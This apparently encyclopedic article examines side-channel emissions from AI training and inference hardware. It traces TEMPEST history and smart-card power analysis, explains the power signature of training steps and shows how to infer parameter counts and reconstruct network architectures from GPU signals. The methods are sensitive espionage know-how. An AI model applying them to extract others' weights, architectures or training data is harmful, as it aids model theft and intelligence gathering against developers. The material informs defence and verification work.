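# Electromagnetic and other side-channel emissions from AI training runs as an intelligence risk

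## Emanations, side channels and the parts of a training run

A computer training an artificial-intelligence (AI) model gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, heat and sound, and its power draw varies with the calculation. Someone who records these effects can sometimes work out what the machine is doing without logging in to it. Intelligence services have exploited such signals from cipher machines for decades. Whether they could learn anything useful about the training of a large AI model is a newer question, and most published attacks on AI hardware measured finished models answering queries rather than models in training.

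### Definitions

An emanation is a signal that equipment gives off unintentionally while it works. Security agencies worry about emanations that carry information. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *compromising emanations* as unintentional signals that would disclose what a system is processing if someone intercepted and analysed them. The hum of a cooling fan is an emanation, but it is compromising only if the fan's speed varies with something secret.

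A side channel is any physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it. The term comes from cryptography, and NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* covers only leaks from cryptosystems, but researchers now also use the term for neural networks. Many side channels are emanations, but not all. If one program slows down because another on the same chip is busy, the delay is a side channel even though no signal leaves the equipment. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering, also distinguishes side channels, which leak by accident, from covert channels, which someone creates on purpose. Malicious software that switches a processor's load on and off to send a message would be using a covert channel.

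The side channels of an AI cluster fall into eight kinds:

- radiated electromagnetic signals, which travel through the air from chips, boards and cables
- magnetic fields around changing currents, which matter mostly close to the source
- power, meaning the electricity that a chip, a rack or a whole building draws from moment to moment
- conducted emissions, which leave along a power line, cable or pipe
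- sound from fans and electrical components under a changing load
- heat in the exhaust air, in the cooling water or on the surface of a chip
- timing, meaning how long an operation takes or how much it delays somebody else's
- network traffic, whose volume and rhythm stay visible even when encryption hides the contents

A single power cable can carry both the slow rise and fall of the machine's power consumption and faster signals that leak out along the copper.

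### From cipher machines to smart cards

The best account of the early history is *TEMPEST*, a declassified internal article from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes it to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to summer 1972.

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter messages with Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer, which combined each message with a one-time tape of key material. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the plaintext (the message before encryption) from them. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher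 centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext without breaking the cipher.

Bell traced the leak to radiation through space, magnetic fields, and signals on power and signal lines. The Signal Corps turned down a modified mixer as too hot and too hard to maintain, told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across, and took no further action. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem on the same model of mixer and read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Government engineers then examined every other cipher machine, and every one they tested radiated. They also found that the voltage on a machine's power line varied with the number of rotors in motion, and that a microphone in the room could pick up enough sound to recover text. NSA's cover name for the problem was TEMPEST, which now refers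 both to spying through emanations and to protection against it.

Published accounts suggest that spies have seldom exploited emanations. Friedman describes an American officer in Japan who, in 1962, found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport about a hundred feet from his cipher centre; by the next day it was gone. Anderson reports that in 1960 British government scientists noticed a faint plaintext signal on the French embassy's enciphered traffic and built equipment to recover it. But he also writes that NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. By his account, the documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the main American target for this kind of spying was the UN missions in New York, and even there only the handful of countries whose computers malware could not reach. Markus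 Kuhn, in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, likewise knew of few published cases in which an attacker gained anything practical. Published cases must undercount, since a service that succeeds has every reason to keep quiet. Still, the pattern is consistent with spies reserving the method for valuable targets that they can get close to but cannot hack. A well-defended cluster that trains on classified data fits that description better than most offices do.

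*Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, published by Wim van Eck in 1985, made the problem widely known. His group at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory reconstructed the picture on a computer screen using an ordinary television set and an add-on that cost about $15. The picture was clear at about 50 metres, or 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. The paper gives a figure of 1 kilometre as well, but only as an estimate. The group also read a word processor's screen from a car outside the building. Screens of that period were unusually easy targets because their signal closely resembled a television broadcast and they drew the same picture repeatedly. A training run is repetitive too, but no household appliance can turn its emissions into readable information.

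Cryptographic keys were a harder target, and the method that worked on them matters for AI. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* described an attack that uses recordings of a smart card's power draw over many encryptions. The attacker guesses a few bits of the key, and the guess predicts whether a certain bit inside the chip was 0 or 1 during each recording. The attacker sorts the recordings into two piles by predicted value, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other. A correct guess leaves a spike in the result. If the guess is wrong, the piles are effectively random and the difference shrinks towards zero, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings. In one demonstration with 10,000 recordings, the effect of a single bit was clearly visible even though it was several times smaller than the ordinary variation between recordings.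 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun extracted keys from almost 50 products this way and noted that radio emissions also leak information.

Later work moved from smart cards to whole computers. LEISec, an academic security laboratory, took decryption keys from laptops at a distance of 50 centimetres with a consumer-grade radio receiver. *ECDH key-extraction via low-bandwidth electromagnetic attacks on PCs* (Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues, 2016), from the same laboratory, describes recovering a key within seconds from a laptop in the next room, through a wall, with about $3,000 of equipment. The researchers could make the laptop decrypt a message of their choice a few dozen times, which a spy may be unable to do. They also concede that most attackers would not go to the trouble, because software flaws offer an easier way in, so their result matters most for machines that are well protected against software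 attacks.

### One training step

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, by repeating one cycle a very large number of times:

1. In the forward pass, each chip runs a batch of training examples through the layers and compares the network's predictions with the right answers.
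2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight: how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. The chips exchange their gradients and average them, so that every copy of the network makes the same correction.
4. Each chip updates the weights. In the simplest scheme, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the average gradient.

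No chip can start the next step before the exchange is complete, so the whole cluster runs in sync. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the electrical load of training clusters, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working in lockstep. Large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of each step, which comes every few seconds. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), heavy calculation typically fills 55–80% of the cycle, and power drops during the rest.

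*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief, large spike in power during the exchange of gradients, rather than a drop. The spike occurs as the network between the machines saturates, and power then falls. The accounts may differ because they concern different hardware or different moments within the exchange. The difference matters little to an observer, who can recognize training from either a dip or a spike because both recur once per step.

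Inference, the running of a trained model to get an output, uses only forward passes, so it computes and exchanges no gradients and leaves the weights fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of both training and inference in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A language model's server processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation and then generates the answer piece by piece, while requests from other users join and leave the batch at every step. In the simulation, this makes power fluctuate across a broad band of frequencies, whereas training has a marked rhythm of roughly one cycle a second. The researchers chose the strength of the inference fluctuations themselves, so the contrast still needs checking against a real facility.

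Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It goes through the same four stages as full training, so to an observer it is a kind of training. Kimpson and colleagues model its power use as cycling more slowly, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second against 0.5 to 1.5 for a full training run, and varying more within each cycle. Between bursts of calculation, power above the building's constant load falls to about 20% of its peak, compared with about 70% in full training. These values are inputs to a model, and the 70% figure does not fit well with the much larger drops reported in *EasyRider*.

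The averaging trick that broke the smart cards works because the key is the same in every recording. A model's weights are also fixed during inference, so an attacker can keep collecting recordings of the same secret, but during training the weights change after every step.

### What there is to steal

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of this kind of attack, sorts the targets into a model's architecture, parameters and inputs. A slightly different division helps when the target is a training run.

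| Secret | What it consists of | What a thief would still need to have the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | The type, order and size of the layers | Hyperparameters, training data and the computing power for a full run |
| Hyperparameters | Settings the developer chooses, such as batch size or learning rate | Architecture, training data and the computing power for a full run |
| Weights | The numbers the network has learned | The architecture, and enough hardware to run it |
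| Training data | The examples the network learns from | Everything else, though the data may be the real prize |

The boundary between architecture and hyperparameters is loose, because the width of a layer is both a setting and part of the structure. The survey's "inputs" are the training data only during training. During inference, the input is a user's query, so an attack that recovers inputs from a finished model recovers a user's question or photograph, not the data that trained the model.

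The secrets also differ in size. An architecture fits on a page, and a learning rate is one number, perhaps with a schedule for changing it. The smart cards in Kocher and colleagues' demonstrations held a 56-bit key. A model with ten billion weights of 16 bits each holds 160 billion bits, nearly three billion times as much. An attacker does not need every bit, since a network can tolerate small errors in its weights, but the gap explains why success against keys does not automatically carry over to weights. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the leakage can vary with the layer and the input.

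### Where the observer stands

A probe on the chip gives the clearest signal but requires the most access. Somebody has to open the server or take the device to a laboratory, which suggests a technician, a contractor or someone in the supply chain. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack called BarraCUDA, which recovered weights of convolutional layers (a type common in image recognition) from the electromagnetic emissions of a GPU running inference.

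Placing a receiver in the next room requires access to the building but not to the machine. A neighbouring tenant in a shared data centre would have that access, and so would a visitor who leaves a device behind. The laptop experiments show what is possible with cryptographic keys. For AI, the nearest equivalent is *Kraken* (2026), which reports the first proof of concept of a far-field attack on a language model, running on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 4090. This attack also targeted inference rather than training. "Far field" means the region in which fields travel as waves. At high frequencies that region can begin within centimetres of the source, so the term does not by itself imply a long range.

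An eavesdropper with a receiver outside the site needs no access to it, only a parked van or a rented room with a suitable view. Friedman wrote that signals radiated by the equipment of his day could be picked up half a mile away or more in some cases. Governments have since sorted equipment by the distance at which it should be safe from an eavesdropper: 1, 20, 120 or 1,200 metres. Anderson writes that ordinary commercial equipment tends to fall in the 120-metre class, with some noisy items in the 1,200-metre class. Neither Friedman's estimate nor Anderson's is based on AI servers, thousands of which may be radiating at once in a single hall.

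A sensor on shared power can sit with the electricity supplier, at a substation or on a neighbour's connection. Anderson notes that radio signals from a computer can also enter the mains and travel into nearby buildings. Of all the positions outside the fence, shared power has the most direct link to training, because the cluster's total load reflects the rhythm of its work. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* concerns the monitoring data that grid operators already collect, and points out that when one training job spans several campuses, their power draw follows the same timing. Anyone with access to that data might therefore learn which sites are working together.

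An attacker who shares hardware with the victim needs no physical access, only an account with the same cloud provider and the luck or skill to land on the same processor. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the Leaky DNN attack, in which a program shared a GPU with a model in training, measured the delays when the chip switched between the two, and recovered details of the model's layers. This kind of access matters more for small runs and for fine-tuning on rented machines, because a developer that fills whole buildings with its own job doesn't share its hardware with other tenants.

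### What each secret is worth

The weights are the most valuable thing a rival developer could steal. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a thief with the weights gets the trained model without paying that. A state would gain the same, plus a copy it could study in private and fine-tune to remove its safeguards. Architecture and hyperparameters are worth less to both, because they let the thief skip failed experiments, which can be expensive, but the thief must still pay for the successful run.

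A proprietary dataset takes money and time to assemble, so stealing one can give a competitor an advantage. A state seeking another state's classified information may want the model only as a way to get the data. Stealing a model can also mean stealing some of its training data, because models sometimes retain parts of what they trained on. Mohammadi and colleagues note that this is a particular concern after fine-tuning on small, sensitive datasets.

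Side channels can also reveal that a training run is under way. A rival might use this to guess the date of a product launch. A state could combine it with a site's total power draw to judge how large another country's programme is and when it is active. Arms-control inspectors would want the same information, and Kimpson and colleagues wrote their paper for them. In their simulations, a power meter detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. However, the meter detects a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also set it off.

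An observer can't learn how to repeat the run from the rhythm on the power line alone. That rhythm is a single number that depends on the size of the model, the batch size, how the developer has divided the work among the chips, the network between them and the chips themselves. Many combinations of these give one cycle a second. To tell them apart, the observer needs a far more detailed signal and generally has to get much closer to the hardware.

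## How a training run produces a readable signal

### From transistor to antenna

The slow pulse on a building's power line and the radio signal from a single graphics card both start with transistors switching. Whenever a transistor changes a wire inside the chip from 0 to 1, the power supply has to charge that wire, which behaves like a tiny capacitor. When the wire goes back to 0, the charge drains away and its energy turns to heat. Over the whole chip, this takes a power of

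P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The factor α is the activity, meaning the fraction of the capacitance that charges up in an average clock cycle.

The chip's design fixes C, but activity, voltage and frequency vary with the workload. A large matrix multiplication raises activity across most of the chip. A lightly loaded chip has low activity and usually lowers its voltage and frequency as well. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, the data-centre GPU used in most of the measurements below, averaged 72.5 watts at idle and 696 watts in a stress test.

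Activity also depends slightly on the data, because a wire that carries a 1 twice in a row needs no new charge. The smart-card attacks exploited these differences. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, so any one number contributes very little to the total power. Power varies mostly with the operation the chip is running.

A modern processor runs at about one volt, so a chip drawing 700 watts needs roughly 700 amperes. Voltage regulators beside the chip supply this current by switching a higher voltage rapidly on and off. When the chip works harder, the regulators draw more from the board, the board draws more from the server's power supply, and the increase passes through the cables to the rack and the building. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes reading a GPU's power pattern from ports that share its supply. Capacitors along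 the way smooth out the fastest changes. A sensor on the cable to a single GPU can pick up changes lasting well under a millisecond, whereas Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic meter for a rack or a building to take only about ten readings a second.

Every current creates a magnetic field, and a changing current radiates. A conductor radiates efficiently only when its length is comparable to the wavelength, which depends on the current's frequency. At one cycle a second, the wavelength is 300,000 kilometres, so no cable in a data centre is long enough to radiate the rhythm of the training steps effectively. At a billion cycles a second (1 GHz), the wavelength is 30 centimetres, about the length of a circuit board.

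Frequency also determines where the near field ends. For a small source, the boundary is at roughly the wavelength divided by 2π, which is 5 centimetres at 1 GHz and 48 metres at 1 MHz. Well inside that distance, the magnetic field of a small loop of current falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth. In the far field, doubling the distance halves it. A slow rhythm can therefore leave the building along the power line, but to travel through the air it has to be carried by a higher-frequency signal.

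### Constant clocks and modulated signals

Computers contain many clocks, and a clock that ticks at the same rate and strength all day reveals nothing about the work. An eavesdropper needs something that changes with the workload. Engineers call the steady signal a carrier and the change imposed on it modulation. In amplitude modulation, the simplest kind, the received signal is

s(t) = [1 + m × a(t)] × cos(2πf₀t)

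where f₀ is the carrier's frequency, a(t) is the chip's activity over time, and m is how strongly that activity affects the carrier. If m is zero, the receiver picks up a pure tone. Otherwise the tone grows and shrinks with the activity, and the receiver can recover a(t) in the same way that an AM radio recovers speech. A rhythm of one cycle a second can cross a room like this.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, give voltage regulators as an example of such carriers, since activity in the circuits they power can change the strength of their signal. Their own attack used the memory clock, which stood out on the six AMD and Nvidia consumer cards they tested, while the core clock was hardly detectable. These cards switch their memory between several speeds as demand changes, so the signal disappears from one frequency and appears at another. The team could distinguish launching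 Chrome from launching Firefox or LibreOffice by the timing of these switches, and identified web pages with up to 93.2% accuracy from six metres away. Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly to stay within legal limits on interference, which lowers the peak at any one frequency but leaves the signal present across a wider band.

Those cards were rendering web pages, not training or running a neural network, and the result may not carry over to AI hardware. A GPU stays busy for long stretches during a training run, so its memory speed probably changes less often. An H100's memory also sits in the same package as the processor, so the wires that could radiate are much shorter. Its regulators look like a more promising source because their load rises and falls with every training step, but Zhan and colleagues did not test data-centre cards.

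Supply current provides more direct evidence about training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 930 five-second recordings of the current into a GPU, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The paper's classifier separated training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Most of the AI signal lay below about 20 kHz, tens of thousands of times slower than the chip's clock. At these frequencies, a recording can show where one operation ends and the next begins, but not the individual multiplications.

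*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, the H100's successor, during idle, inference and training. The probe blocked anything slower than 34 cycles a second, so it could not register a once-a-second rhythm directly. However, the analysis also tracked how the strength of the faster ripple rose and fell, and a slow rhythm can still appear in those changes. A model fitted only to idle and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, against 0.6% of windows that contained only text generation. The monitored network had just 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, and the probe was on that chip's own supply.

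### One step in the power trace

A large run spreads each step over thousands of chips, which changes the power trace. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) presents power readings from a production training job on racks of H100s. Its authors, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, worry that swings in power draw could damage generators and the grid. Readers can use their account to follow one step through the trace.

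In the forward pass, power rises close to the chip's rated maximum, which is 700 watts for an H100. It can exceed that limit for about 50 milliseconds at a time while the average over a second stays within it. Most language models stack many nearly identical layers, so a detailed enough recording shows a similar pattern of operations repeating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* mentions variations lasting less than a millisecond within each phase and attributes them to the different operations the GPU runs.

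Power stays high in the backward pass, which needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and so takes roughly twice as long. The backward pass processes the layers in reverse order. A meter that samples slowly records the two passes as one plateau.

Power then dips as the chips exchange gradients and those that finished early wait for the slowest. Choukse and colleagues write that power can fall close to the idle level. They attribute the fall to the end of the calculations rather than the start of the exchange. Developers try to overlap calculation and exchange by sending the gradients of some layers while the chip still works on others. This makes the dip shorter and shallower, but most training jobs still involve some waiting at the end of a step.

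During the brief weight update, the chip reads and rewrites every weight, along with the running averages that most training methods keep for each one, but does little arithmetic on each. Its memory is therefore busy while most of its arithmetic units are idle. Inference has no such step, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update makes training particularly recognisable. According to Kimpson, they also built a second test that flags each update separately.

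Power also drops at longer intervals, when the run pauses to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model kept in case of a failure. In the production data, the time between power drops ranges from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job, and most of the fluctuation's energy lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates how large the swing can become. If an H100 drops from 700 watts to about 100 and its power supply is 90% efficient, its draw from the grid changes by 667 watts. For 100,000 H100s in lockstep, the swing is 66.7 megawatts. If the chips compute for 80% of each cycle, the main component is a sine wave at the step frequency with an amplitude of 24.9 megawatts. The rest lies at multiples of that frequency, in proportions that depend on the shape of the cycle, so an observer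 can in principle learn both how long each step lasts and what share of it the chips spend computing.

Swings this large may become less common because grid operators dislike them. Nvidia's newer GB200 can hold its power above a floor between bursts of work, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power trace. Both methods flatten total power, but faster variations near the chip may remain.

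### What the measured traces look like

Few companies publish their power data, so some of the most detailed public traces come from a research computer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in the US. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power every 0.1 seconds on machines with four H100 GPUs and two CPUs each, and NLR published the recordings as the *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. The readings come from the chips' own power reporting, which has an error of about 5% for the GPUs. Readings at this rate can resolve a training step that lasts seconds, but they blur the operations inside it.

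One job fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 8 to 64 GPUs. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The power trace starts with about three minutes of loading. Power then fluctuates rapidly, with quieter periods in between, and training pauses every 48 steps to evaluate the model.

The fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of machines, which means they rose and fell together across the machines. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of machines, so eight times as many machines would have produced only about 2.8 times the variation. Some of this shared variation comes from loading and evaluation, which also happen on all the machines at once, so it isn't purely a measure of the training steps.

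A second job trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 64 GPUs. Its power draw ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, with particularly large swings during evaluation, when the model generates sample images. The developer's testing schedule may therefore be the most conspicuous feature of a slowly sampled power trace.

Vercellino and colleagues ran inference with Llama-3 70B on a single four-GPU machine. Power rose quickly and levelled off at around 2.8 kilowatts once there were enough requests, with occasional sudden drops. A high load with some drops therefore does not prove that a model is being trained. Regular repetition is better evidence of training, although Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of offline inference can also produce a regular cycle.

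Published figures for the depth of the dip vary widely. Choukse and colleagues describe power falling almost to idle. Fischer, Alden and colleagues, in *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, find a ripple of up to 16% in public recordings of H100 machines that were training GPT-3 and fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. On a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation of only a few watts, or 0.4%, on a draw of about 370 watts.

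The figures differ partly because they were measured differently. A chip running alone doesn't wait for others, so its power draw lacks the deepest part of the cycle. The public recordings contain one reading a second, which averages out short dips, and they cover whole racks, where fans and other components draw power throughout.

The number of chips also affects which rhythms stand out. The A100's power controller produces a slow oscillation, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, whenever the load varies. Kimpson and colleagues expect the oscillations of separate controllers to add up like independent noise. Across 10,000 chips, the combined oscillation would be about 100 times as large as one controller's, while a synchronised training rhythm would grow 10,000-fold.

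### Working backwards from the step time

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. The length of a step is therefore

t = 6 × N × B / (K × R)

where N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in a step, K the number of chips and R the effective speed of each chip, averaged over the whole step including the waiting.

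One training step on 500,000 tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters needs 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. If 64 chips each manage an effective 400 trillion operations a second (400 TFLOP/s), together they perform 2.56 × 10¹⁶ a second, so the step takes about 8.2 seconds. Training on 100 million tokens takes 200 steps, or about 27 minutes.

An observer who measures 8.2 seconds, and who knows the number and speed of the chips, can run the formula backwards. The result is N × B = 3.5 × 10¹⁶, which is the product of parameters and batch size. Many different runs share that product:

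| Parameters | Tokens per step | Step time | Steps for 100 million tokens | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 5 million | 8.2 s | 20 | 2.7 min |
| 35 billion | 1 million | 8.2 s | 100 | 14 min |
| 70 billion | 500,000 | 8.2 s | 200 | 27 min |
| 140 billion | 250,000 | 8.2 s | 400 | 55 min |

An observer who knew how many tokens the developer was using could work out the model's size from the total training time. But the token count is usually secret too, and a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens would also take 200 steps and 27 minutes.

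Even the product is uncertain, because the observer can estimate the number of chips from total power but has to guess their effective speed. Guesses from 300 to 500 TFLOP/s put the product between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10¹⁶. The figure of six operations is also an assumption. LoRA needs closer to four, since it skips the gradients of the frozen weights. Some developers save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, which raises the figure to about eight.

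To separate the number of parameters from the batch size, the observer needs a quantity that depends on only one of them. The duration of the weight update is a good candidate because it depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens. In the example, if the chips share the update equally, each handles about 1.1 billion weights. Moving some 30 bytes per weight at the H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second takes roughly 10 milliseconds. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table would take roughly 5 milliseconds. A probe on a GPU's supply cable might distinguish the two, but a meter that takes ten readings a second could not. The gradient exchange also grows with the number of parameters, but much of it is hidden because it overlaps with the calculation.

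An observer can use other information to narrow the range without a better sensor. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 64 chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most about 320 billion parameters unless the developer stores some of the data elsewhere. If the developer is fine-tuning a public model and the observer knows which one, the observer can look up the number of parameters and calculate the batch size from the step time. Signals measured closer to the chip can also expose the layers themselves, and experiments have tried to recover a network's structure this way.

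### Averaging over many steps

A signal too weak to read in one training step may become readable over many. Readability depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up. Suppose n steps contain the same pattern, with independent noise in each. When the observer aligns the n recordings and adds them, the pattern's amplitude grows n-fold, but the noise partly cancels, so its amplitude grows only by the square root of n. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, signal power rises by a factor of n² and noise power by a factor of n, so the ratio improves n-fold.

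Averaging over the 200 steps in the example improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 200, or 23 decibels. If the signal starts at a thousandth of the noise power, 200 steps raise it to a fifth of the noise power, and 20,000 steps would raise it to 20 times the noise power. Long training runs are therefore better targets for averaging than short fine-tuning jobs, other things being equal.

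Averaging power measurements over more training steps gives an observer a clearer picture of the network's architecture, because the architecture's effect on power repeats from step to step. Averaging does not clarify the weights or the data, because the small part of the power that depends on them differs at each step and averages towards a constant.

Averaging over steps does not remove noise that is synchronised with the signal. If someone is trying to isolate one chip among 64, the other 63 repeat the same cycle at the same time, so their emissions remain in the average. Emissions from a neighbouring job with a different step time tend to average out.

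All of this assumes that the observer can line up the steps. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. If the observer assumes a fixed period, the timing error grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after 100 steps the predicted start is typically off by a whole step. Real runs also drift, because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the work by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

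In their simulations of power at a building's meter, a test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm did not drift, 59% when it drifted by about 0.1 cycles a second, and 23% at 0.4. A method that tracked the changing rhythm detected every run in all three cases. Reconstructing what happens within a step is harder than detecting the rhythm, and the observer would have to align each recording on a recognisable event, such as the end of the dip.

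Small timing errors that remain after alignment erase the fine detail first. If they vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ seconds, averaging multiplies the amplitude of a component at frequency f by exp(−2π²f²σ²). If σ is 82 milliseconds, or 1% of the 8.2-second step, a component at one cycle per second keeps 88% of its amplitude, while one at ten cycles per second practically disappears. If the model has 80 layers and the whole batch passes through them at once, each layer takes about 34 milliseconds in the forward pass. The average would still show the plateau and the dip, but not individual layers.

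Training steps are also harder to align when sequence lengths vary, meaning that training examples have different numbers of tokens. A batch of long documents takes more time than a batch of short ones, and because the chips wait for each other, one long document on one chip can delay them all. Stretching or squeezing the recordings to the same length does not fully correct for this, because sequence length changes the shape of a step as well as its duration. Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with each other, takes time proportional to the square of the sequence length, while most of the remaining work grows only in direct proportion. Developers often avoid the variation by packing text into blocks of equal length, which uses the chips more efficiently and also makes the steps easier to align.

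## Recovering a network's structure from electromagnetic signals

Many different networks can produce the same step time, but a sensor close to a single GPU can narrow down which one is running. A GPU works through a network one layer after another, and each kind of layer uses the chip's arithmetic units and memory differently, so the signal changes when the GPU moves to the next layer. Researchers have used these changes to reconstruct the structure of unfamiliar networks, first by measuring at a GPU's power cable and later by measuring from the next room. All the neural-network experiments below targeted a trained model running inference on one chip.

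### How the reconstruction works

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest account of the method. Most of the target networks were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small squares of weights, called kernels, across an image, and each kernel produces a new image. The stride is the number of pixels a kernel moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the image.

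The attacker starts by profiling, which means running known networks on the same model of GPU as the victim's and recording the signal. Common AI software can log every operation with a timestamp, so a script can automatically label each stretch of the recording with the operation that produced it. Maia and colleagues recorded 500 networks, some standard and some random, containing 70,933 operations in total. They used the labelled recordings to train a neural network to identify operations from the signal.

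The attacker then captures the victim's signal while the GPU processes one batch of inputs. Maia and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit this batch and knows its dimensions. The batch's contents don't matter, because they barely affect the signal.

The program uses short pauses to divide the recording into layers. All the GPU's units have to finish one operation before the next begins, and the signal drops sharply while they wait.

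The program classifies each piece partly by its neighbours, because some operations tend to follow others. For example, pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with a single value, usually comes after a convolution. The program then merges adjacent pieces of the same type and removes implausible results, such as an activation function (the simple nonlinear function applied to a layer's sums) that appears to last longer than the convolution before it.

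A larger layer needs more arithmetic, so the length of its piece of the signal can be used to estimate its size. The next operation also helps with this estimate, because its work is roughly proportional to the size of the layer's output. Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network to estimate each setting of each type of layer.

Layers estimated separately may not fit together, so the last step is to find a valid network that is as close as possible to the estimates. If xᵢ* is the estimate for setting i, the program chooses whole numbers xᵢ that minimise

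Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

while obeying rules that every working network must satisfy. For example, each layer's output must be the same size as the next layer's input. If the program estimates 62 outputs for one layer and 66 inputs for the next, the smallest adjustment is to set both to 64. Convolutions have their own rule, which in the usual case is

output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − kernel width) / stride⌋ + 1

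where the brackets mean rounding down. An image 224 pixels wide, with a kernel width of 3, padding of 1 and a stride of 2, produces an output 112 pixels wide. If the program had estimated 110, it would correct the figure to 112.

### From the power cable to the next room

Maia and colleagues used a $3 magnetic sensor that had to sit within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. On an Nvidia Titan V, their program correctly labelled 96.8% of the points in the recordings, but about 75% of those points belonged to convolutions, which last a long time and are easy to recognise. The program was less accurate on rare and brief operations. For example, only 37% of its average pooling labels were correct.

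The edit distance treats long and short operations equally. It is the number of operations someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the reconstruction, divided by the number in the real network. Of the 64 test networks, 40 needed no corrections. The average distance for all 64 was 0.118, so the other 24 averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three operations.

Maia and colleagues also trained their reconstructions of seven well-known networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. The copies were about as accurate as the originals, but similar accuracy is weak evidence that the structures matched. The copy of AlexNet, an early image network, scored about 85% and the original about 82%, so their structures probably differed.

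The attack transferred well between two cards of the same model in different computers, labelling 94.5% of points correctly. When the training data left out the victim's card model, accuracy ranged from 61.3% for an old GTX 960 to 93.9% for a GTX 1080, which had closely related cards in the data. All these tests kept the software versions constant. Maia and colleagues could also pick out one card in a computer with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart, but they did not try to reconstruct a network spread across the cards.

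An attacker has to reach the server to put a sensor on a GPU's power cable. A study of web browsing that Zhan and colleagues presented in 2022 suggested that an attacker might not need to get so close. In some directions, a graphics card's signal was still usable at six metres, the longest distance the researchers' office allowed. An all-metal computer case weakened the signal on some sides, but the researchers could still pick it up from three metres or more in many directions.

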